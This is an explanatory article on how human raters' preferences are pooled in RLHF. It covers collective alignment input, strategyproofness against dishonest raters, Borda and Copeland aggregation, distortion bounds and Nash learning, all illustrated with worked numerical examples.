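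OpenAI compared participants' rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement on a ranking does not show that participants would support the rule behind it, because they may have preferred the same response for other reasons.

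Where the rankings differed, researchers and an AI model separately tried to infer what changes to the Model Spec would satisfy participants. This is the same problem as inferring the reasons behind old ratings, except that participants' written explanations helped. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they supported the proposed changes. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

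By Coyne's definitions, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority. OpenAI disclosed that it selected the prompts and kept the final decision. It also acknowledged that an update process with many automated parts might not be legitimate enough, and that participants had judged responses without weighing broader trade-offs. For example, someone might welcome a more permissive answer in one conversation without considering how the same rule would affect children. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods the company is investing in.

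### Strategic rating

In elections, people sometimes vote dishonestly to get a result they prefer. Conitzer and colleagues show how a rater could do the same. Suppose a rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would produce an average of 5, but a rating of 0 would lower the average to 4, which is closer to 3. If the developer used the median instead, the result would be 6 either way, so the rater would gain nothing by lying. A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever benefit from misreporting their preferences.

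Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting a less pressing problem for RLHF than for elections, because RLHF has so many options and produces a scoring rule rather than a single winner. A voter knows which rival candidate to mark down, but a rater can't easily predict how one dishonest comparison will affect millions of future answers. Dai and Fleisig also cite a study of a simpler kind of machine learning, which found that around 10% of raters would have to coordinate to change a model's output substantially.

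That threshold is reassuring only if the pool is large. In Anthropic's early project, 20 workers supplied 80% of the data, an average of 4% each, so three typical workers from that group would together exceed 10%. Online, one person may also pretend to be several, a danger Conitzer and colleagues mention for internet voting.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that manipulation can work in principle. One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers, which can be pictured as differing in accuracy and warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for warmth. One rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth.

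If both raters are honest, A is worth 0.5 to each of them, for a total of 1, and B is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second. A method that maximises the total picks A. But the first rater, who doesn't care about warmth, can pretend to dislike it as much as they like accuracy. A then appears to be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to them, so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. As a result, the first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

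Whole-response ratings make such lies easy to hide. The first rater only has to choose colder answers consistently for the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a strong preference for them. Nobody who sees only the choices can tell a sincere dislike of warmth from a pretended one. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the policy from one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating the importance of a feature that matters to nobody.

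With *k* raters and no further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible total value, which is 2.5% for a team of 40. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. That person may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both fixed options may be useless.

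Developers can get better results if they can separate the features. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's weights separately and take the median weight for each feature. Suppose three raters give warmth weights of 0, 1 and 1. If the first pretends that their weight is −5, the average falls from 0.67 to −1, but the median stays at 1. Because the estimates contain errors, the method chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians.

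This method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The policy's shortfall from the best one is at most roughly proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

Both bounds also depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

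The method also requires that the policy be able to vary every feature independently, because separate medians don't protect against lies when features are bundled. If the model can give the right dose only in a cold answer, a rater who cares about doses has a reason to pretend to dislike warmth, since a median that disfavors warmth would also produce more correct doses.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to combine people's preferences once they are known. They show that holding a separate vote on each choice the system will face between two actions is strategyproof if the vote counts only which action each person prefers. In a vote between two options, lying can only help the option one likes less, and exaggeration has no effect. The disadvantage is that separate votes ignore how strongly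 people feel, which is why they rejected every bridge in the three-bridges example even though each district badly wanted its own.

These proofs show what a determined manipulator could do, but they don't establish how often raters try to manipulate results. Paid raters usually have little to gain from changing a model's behaviour. Dai and Fleisig think that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are probably more common problems than manipulation. A rater who wants to keep the job has a reason to guess what the company would say, especially if the company screens raters for agreement with its own answers. People would have more reason to manipulate a public process with binding results, so strategyproofness matters most when raters have authority over the outcome.

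### Different raters for different items

Coyne recommends splitting the task into dimensions and using a different kind of rater for each. In the answer to the person with the symptoms, doctors could check the dose, because it is a factual matter. The company could decide how formal the tone should be, since its reputation is at stake. A sample of the community could judge whether a joke in the answer is offensive. A representative panel with real authority could decide whether the AI should take sides on a controversial political question.

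This advice would resolve many of the conflicts between roles. The company could check its tone raters against its own preferences without removing dissenters from the panel on politics. It could also combine answers differently for each question, keeping the percentage of raters who find the joke offensive but settling on one answer about the dose. But even experts need clear instructions. When giving overall preferences, the clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* often chose medical answers for reasons other than safety.

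Separate groups of raters can produce data that fit together badly, as happened in an early Anthropic project. Its core dataset contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. In the helpfulness task, workers chose the more helpful response and the conversation continued from it. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more *harmful* response, so conversations tended to get worse. The researchers believed this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that future projects continue conversations from the better response in both tasks.

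Some items are also hard to assign to separate groups because they depend on each other. For example, whether reassurance is kind or cruel depends on how dangerous the symptom is, so people who judge the tone need to know whether the diagnosis is right.

The hardest problem is deciding how much each dimension should count. Coyne acknowledges that his proposal leaves this open, but points out that any method with a single reward contains such weights, even if nobody chose them. He suggests asking which of the three roles suits the question of weights. If it is authority, a representative panel would have to choose between responses whose strengths conflict, such as a frank answer that offends some people and a polite one that leaves something out. The panel would again be judging bundles, but in cases chosen to reveal its priorities, and with separate judgments of each part already available.

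### The case for treating raters as voters

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI system affects. They expect wider participation to make the system fairer, reduce the number of overlooked mistakes and increase public acceptance. Since developers can't consult everyone, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Alternatively, people could elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust.

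A representative sample would not be enough to give raters authority in Coyne's sense. The company would also have to agree to follow their decisions within reasonable limits, and to stop removing people for disagreeing. Coyne warns that a company claiming public authority without accepting these conditions could blame "the public" for a harmful answer, even though its own staff had chosen the raters, the questions and which results to use.

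Democratic elections give every voter equal weight, but Conitzer and colleagues note that developers might have good reason to give experienced raters more. That is sensible for a question about a drug's dose, where a hundred laypeople may share the same misconception, but much harder to justify for political questions on which reasonable people disagree.

Many disagreements don't require a collective decision. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences that an AI system can adapt to each user from judgments that must apply to everyone. If half of users like long answers and half like short ones, the system can give each group what it wants. A personal setting can't resolve whether the system should help someone write political propaganda, because that decision also affects people who never use the system.

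Treating raters as voters on rules that affect everyone would also change their task. OpenAI had participants rank responses to individual prompts, and concluded that people would need more context and time to deliberate before it could capture how principles interact. Voters in an assembly can hear arguments, ask what a rule would do in other cases and propose amendments, while a rater who can only pick the better of two finished answers can't do any of these things.

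## What happens when many raters' verdicts on whole responses are pooled?

Under ideal conditions, a reward model fitted to many raters' comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which measures how often raters prefer each response to the others.

Suppose three raters prefer response A to B and B to C, while two others prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how often each response in the left-hand column wins.

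| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average, so it wins the Borda count, even though most raters prefer A to B. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a separate score for each response and the same mix of opponents for every response. It has four steps:

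1. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, and the push is larger when the result is more surprising. The pushes on one response add up to its actual wins minus the wins that the model predicts.
2. At the best fit, these pushes cancel out, so each response's predicted win rate equals its actual one.
3. All responses face the same mix of opponents, so a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.
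4. The response with the higher actual win rate must therefore have the higher score.

In the example, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A. More data would not correct this, because no three scores can reproduce all the win rates in the table.

The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable. For example, it can place response B, which everyone ranks first or second, above response A, which two raters rank last. Critics object that the rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

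The result also depends on which responses are in the data. Without C, A would beat B. A would also beat B if three near-copies of A were added, because raters would compare B with A or its copies more often and with C less often. This matters for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide how to measure closeness.

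### Taking the majority first

Some developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the example, A then wins both its comparisons, B wins one and C wins none. A reward model trained on these labels ranks A first. This ranking follows the *Copeland rule*, which orders responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote.

Majority labels match the preference of the three raters who chose A over B, but a 3–2 result gets the same label as a unanimous one. Both procedures use the same raters and opinions, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning can change which response the policy learns to produce.

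### Anscombe's five voters as raters

Anscombe's paradox can also appear in pooled ratings. The table below reuses the example from Baharav and colleagues, with raters choosing between a response that contains three items and an empty answer worth 0. The last two columns show how often each rater would choose the response if choices followed the logistic curve. The scale multiplies the total before it goes into the formula, so a higher scale means more consistent choices.

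| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total | Thumb | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Down | 27% | 12% |
| Rater 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Down | 27% | 12% |
| Rater 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Down | 27% | 12% |
| Rater 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | Up | 95% | 99.8% |
| Rater 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | Up | 95% | 99.8% |
| Pooled | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 | Down, 3–2 | 54% | 47% |

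The average score is in the response's favour, but most raters give it a thumbs down. If raters' choices follow a logistic model, the pooled verdict depends on how noisy those choices are. The response beats the empty answer at scale 1 and loses to it at scale 2, even though each rater's opinion of every item is the same at both scales.

Greater consistency hardly raises support from raters 4 and 5, who already choose the response almost every time at scale 1, but it makes raters 1, 2 and 3 much less likely to choose it. Very noisy raters would give a result closer to the average score, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero. A total of +3 then raises the chance of acceptance about three times as much as a total of −1 lowers it.

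Averaging the scores avoids the paradox here because the raters' totals and the items' totals add up to the same number. Each opinion is worth +1 or −1, so every item with majority support has a positive total, and a response made up of such items must have a positive average. Reducing each rater's total to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down brings the paradox back, because a total of +3 then counts the same as a total of +1.

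An average of raters' scores can go against the majority when a few raters feel strongly. It also gives more influence to raters who habitually use the ends of the scale. A developer who averages scores has to assume that one rater's +3 means about the same as another's.

### Using the full range of ratings

Many developers collect graded ratings and then discard the grades, as the Anthropic project with the eight-point scale did. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could make better use of such ratings. In their example, an abortion policy and a traffic policy each have 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions on the abortion policy might cluster at the extremes, while opinions on the traffic policy might stay near the middle.

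The researchers asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they were discussing politics with relatives. The workers answered on an 11-point scale. The researchers then used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict how the other 19 had answered.

The simple method took the share of workers who gave each answer and adjusted it towards the typical pattern. The more sophisticated method trained a small neural network on the individual answers. The network could learn, for example, that one worker was unusually harsh, so a mildly negative answer from that worker suggested that others would answer positively.

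With only two possible answers, the network needed about 17 workers to match the simple method with 18. It needed 44% fewer workers with a five-point scale and 54% fewer with an 11-point scale. With measures of error closer to those used for training reward models, the reductions were 29% and 36%.

The network also needs extra ratings to learn from. In one of the researchers' examples, the simple method uses 20 ratings on each of 10,000 questions, or 200,000 in total. The network uses 14 per question, plus 20 on each of 1,000 training questions, or 160,000 in total, which is 20% fewer.

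Kagrecha and colleagues did not train a reward model or a language model, so the benefit for RLHF is plausible but untested. The benefit also depends on what the developer predicts. In the five-rater example, a developer who perfectly predicted all the scores could calculate the average of +0.6, but one who perfectly predicted only the share of thumbs-up would get 40%, and the response would still lose.

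### Linear social choice

The Borda proof assumes that every response can have its own score, but a real reward model also has to score responses that nobody has rated. *Linear social choice* studies this problem using the same model of opinions as Dai and Fleisig, in which a response's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features. The reward model is also a weighted sum, but with only one set of weights for everybody.

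*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) summarises work on two requirements for such a model. *Pareto optimality*, a weaker form of the unanimity requirement described earlier, means that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher, even if only slightly. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the model should rank the responses in the majority's order. Linear Bradley–Terry reward models can violate both requirements. The first example in this section shows how the second can fail, since majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, but the model ranks B first.

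More surprisingly, a reward model can go against a unanimous opinion. Three raters can illustrate a counterexample that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Two of them like detail and warmth equally, while the third dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Fitted score |
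|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

Every comparison among A, B and C splits two to one, so the model puts the same gap, 0.47, between A and B as between B and C. A has one more unit of detail than B, so a unit of detail must be worth 0.47. B has one more unit of both detail and warmth than C, but the gap is the same, so warmth appears to be worth nothing. All three raters prefer D to C, but the model gives D a lower score because it has slightly less detail, even though it has slightly more warmth.

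The full counterexample also has near-copies of A and B, and its training data includes the comparison between C and D. The model still gets that comparison wrong because C and D are so similar that correcting the mistake would barely improve the overall fit, while changing the weights would worsen the fit for the larger differences.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with limits on their parameters. They show that spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions in feature space can restore unanimity for linear models under idealised assumptions, but majority consistency can still fail. Micha describes a modified version of the Copeland rule that meets both requirements.

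These carefully constructed cases don't show how often real reward models contradict a unanimous group. Large groups of raters are seldom unanimous anyway, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to criteria instead of people, treating helpfulness and low toxicity as two voters. A reward model could then score one response above another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### How much value can pooling lose?

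Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by comparing two policies: the best one a developer could choose if they knew how much every person valued every response, and the one they get from comparisons. A method's *distortion* is the first policy's average value to users divided by the second's, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

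They assume that people value responses between 0 and 1 and choose according to the logistic curve, with a scale β. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many people take part. To see why, suppose β = 5. About 20% of people value one response, A, at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the data contain no clue that A is special. But A's average value is 0.20, while each of the others averages only 0.08. With many responses to choose from, a developer would probably pick one worth about 40% as much as A.

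The Borda count has a weaker guarantee than the best method. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, tightened the upper limit to twice the formula above and proved the same limit for the Copeland rule. The table uses the smaller of the two upper limits for Borda.

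| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Guarantee for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

More consistent raters make the guarantees worse, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. The five raters showed the same effect when the scale rose from 1 to 2.

RLHF can do much worse than the Borda count when the penalty for drifting keeps the policy close to the starting model. Suppose β = 10, and 4,999 people in 5,000 value responses A, B and C at 0.1, 0 and 1. The last person values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The starting model almost never produces C, and the penalty stops it from learning to, so the policy can effectively choose only between A and B. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons in the data are between C and one of the other two.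 A and B both lose almost every time, but B wins slightly more often because the last person strongly prefers it to C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A is worth about 500 times as much on average.

This example requires a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the policy can produce. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of responses from a recent version of the policy. Gölz and colleagues did not determine how bad RLHF can be when there is no mismatch.

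In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) calculate limits on distortion that depend on the number of features, *d*, but not on the number of responses or raters. They assume that people rank responses without error, and that the features and weights are never negative and always add up to 1.

One rule picks the response with the most of each of the *d* features, and raters then vote among these *d* finalists. Every rater gives some feature a weight of at least 1/*d*. If the responses are varied enough to represent all raters' tastes, one finalist has at least 1/*d* of that feature, so the rater's favourite finalist is worth at least 1/*d*² to them. The winner gets at least 1/*d* of the votes, so its average value is at least 1/*d*³. No response's average value can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most *d*³.

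No rule that always picks a single winner can guarantee distortion lower than roughly *d*². Rules that choose at random, with carefully set probabilities, can reduce it to roughly √*d* if the features of each response are known. Even √*d* is a weak guarantee for a model with thousands of features. All these results describe the worst case, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much value a particular company loses.

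### When several responses are acceptable

Pooling can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Some people would accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Training towards a single best answer may teach the model only one of these dates.

The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt, marking each response separately as acceptable or unacceptable. For 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two responses each had the support of two or more people. One group of responses had majority support for 73 prompts, but won only 14 when the researchers counted just the most accepted response for each prompt and broke ties.

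The 79% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. However, in 70% of cases a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt, which a forced choice would have concealed.

Chua and colleagues did not train a model, and training with a reward model doesn't necessarily eliminate the runner-up. If the reward model gives two acceptable responses similar scores and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is strong, the policy can keep producing both. The loss of the runner-up becomes severe when developers keep only the winner's label or push the policy hard towards the highest score.

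### Remedies for disagreement

*Nash learning from human feedback* treats training as a game in which two policies each write a response and raters choose between them, instead of giving each response a single score. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat on average. In the first example of this section, that policy always produces A, which beats both alternatives. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all by the same margin, the policy produces each of them a third of the time. In social choice theory, such a mixture is a *maximal lottery*.

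Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee in their model, even with a limit on how far the policy can drift. Developers can't list every possible response, so they approximate the solution by training the policy against versions of itself.

Other methods preserve the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues describe training a small set of reward models whose combined choices match how the raters split. For the five raters who ranked A, B and C, one model weighted 60% could rank A first and another weighted 40% could rank B first. A developer could show users both responses, or produce each in proportion to its support.

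Some developers may know enough about their users to give different groups different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for overlapping groups, such as beginners and people who like short answers. It gives each group nearly the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole.

They tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test was small, and the method requires information about each user's groups.

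Collecting slightly more data from each rater can also help. Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell indifferent raters from raters who firmly disagree, which one comparison per person can't do.

### Why these remedies leave the bundle intact

None of these methods shows which parts of a response people like. In the three-item example at scale 2, Nash learning would choose the empty answer over the full response, because the full response wins only 47% of the time.

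Offering a shorter response without item 3 recreates the cycle from the original voting example, in which each of the three options loses to another. If raters always choose the response they value more and split evenly when indifferent, every win is by 60% to 40%. Nash learning would then produce each of the three responses a third of the time, with an average value of 0.33, even though always giving the full response would average 0.6.

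Keeping the percentage of raters who gave each verdict would preserve the 60% rejection rate for the full response, but not the raters' reasons. A method that groups raters by verdict would put raters 1, 2 and 3 together, although any two of them agree on only one item. If the policy gave that group an empty answer, each member would get a value of 0 instead of the 1 they could have had from a response containing only the item they like.

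| Method | Disagreement between people | Bundling within a response |
|---|---|---|
| Average of graded scores | Counts how strongly people feel, if they use the scale alike | Avoids the paradox in the five-rater example, but hides which items people like |
| Nash learning | Handles majority cycles and limits the worst-case loss | Not addressed |
| Several reward models | Preserves the share of people on each side | Not addressed |
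| Different policies for different groups | Serves each group, if the groups are known | Not addressed |
| Item-level ratings | Still requires a rule for pooling opinions | Shows what each person thinks of each item |

Separate ratings of the items would reveal the three raters' different tastes, and a personalised system could give each rater the item they want. But a developer who needs one response for everyone and takes a majority vote on each item would end up with the full response again, which most of the raters like less than no answer.
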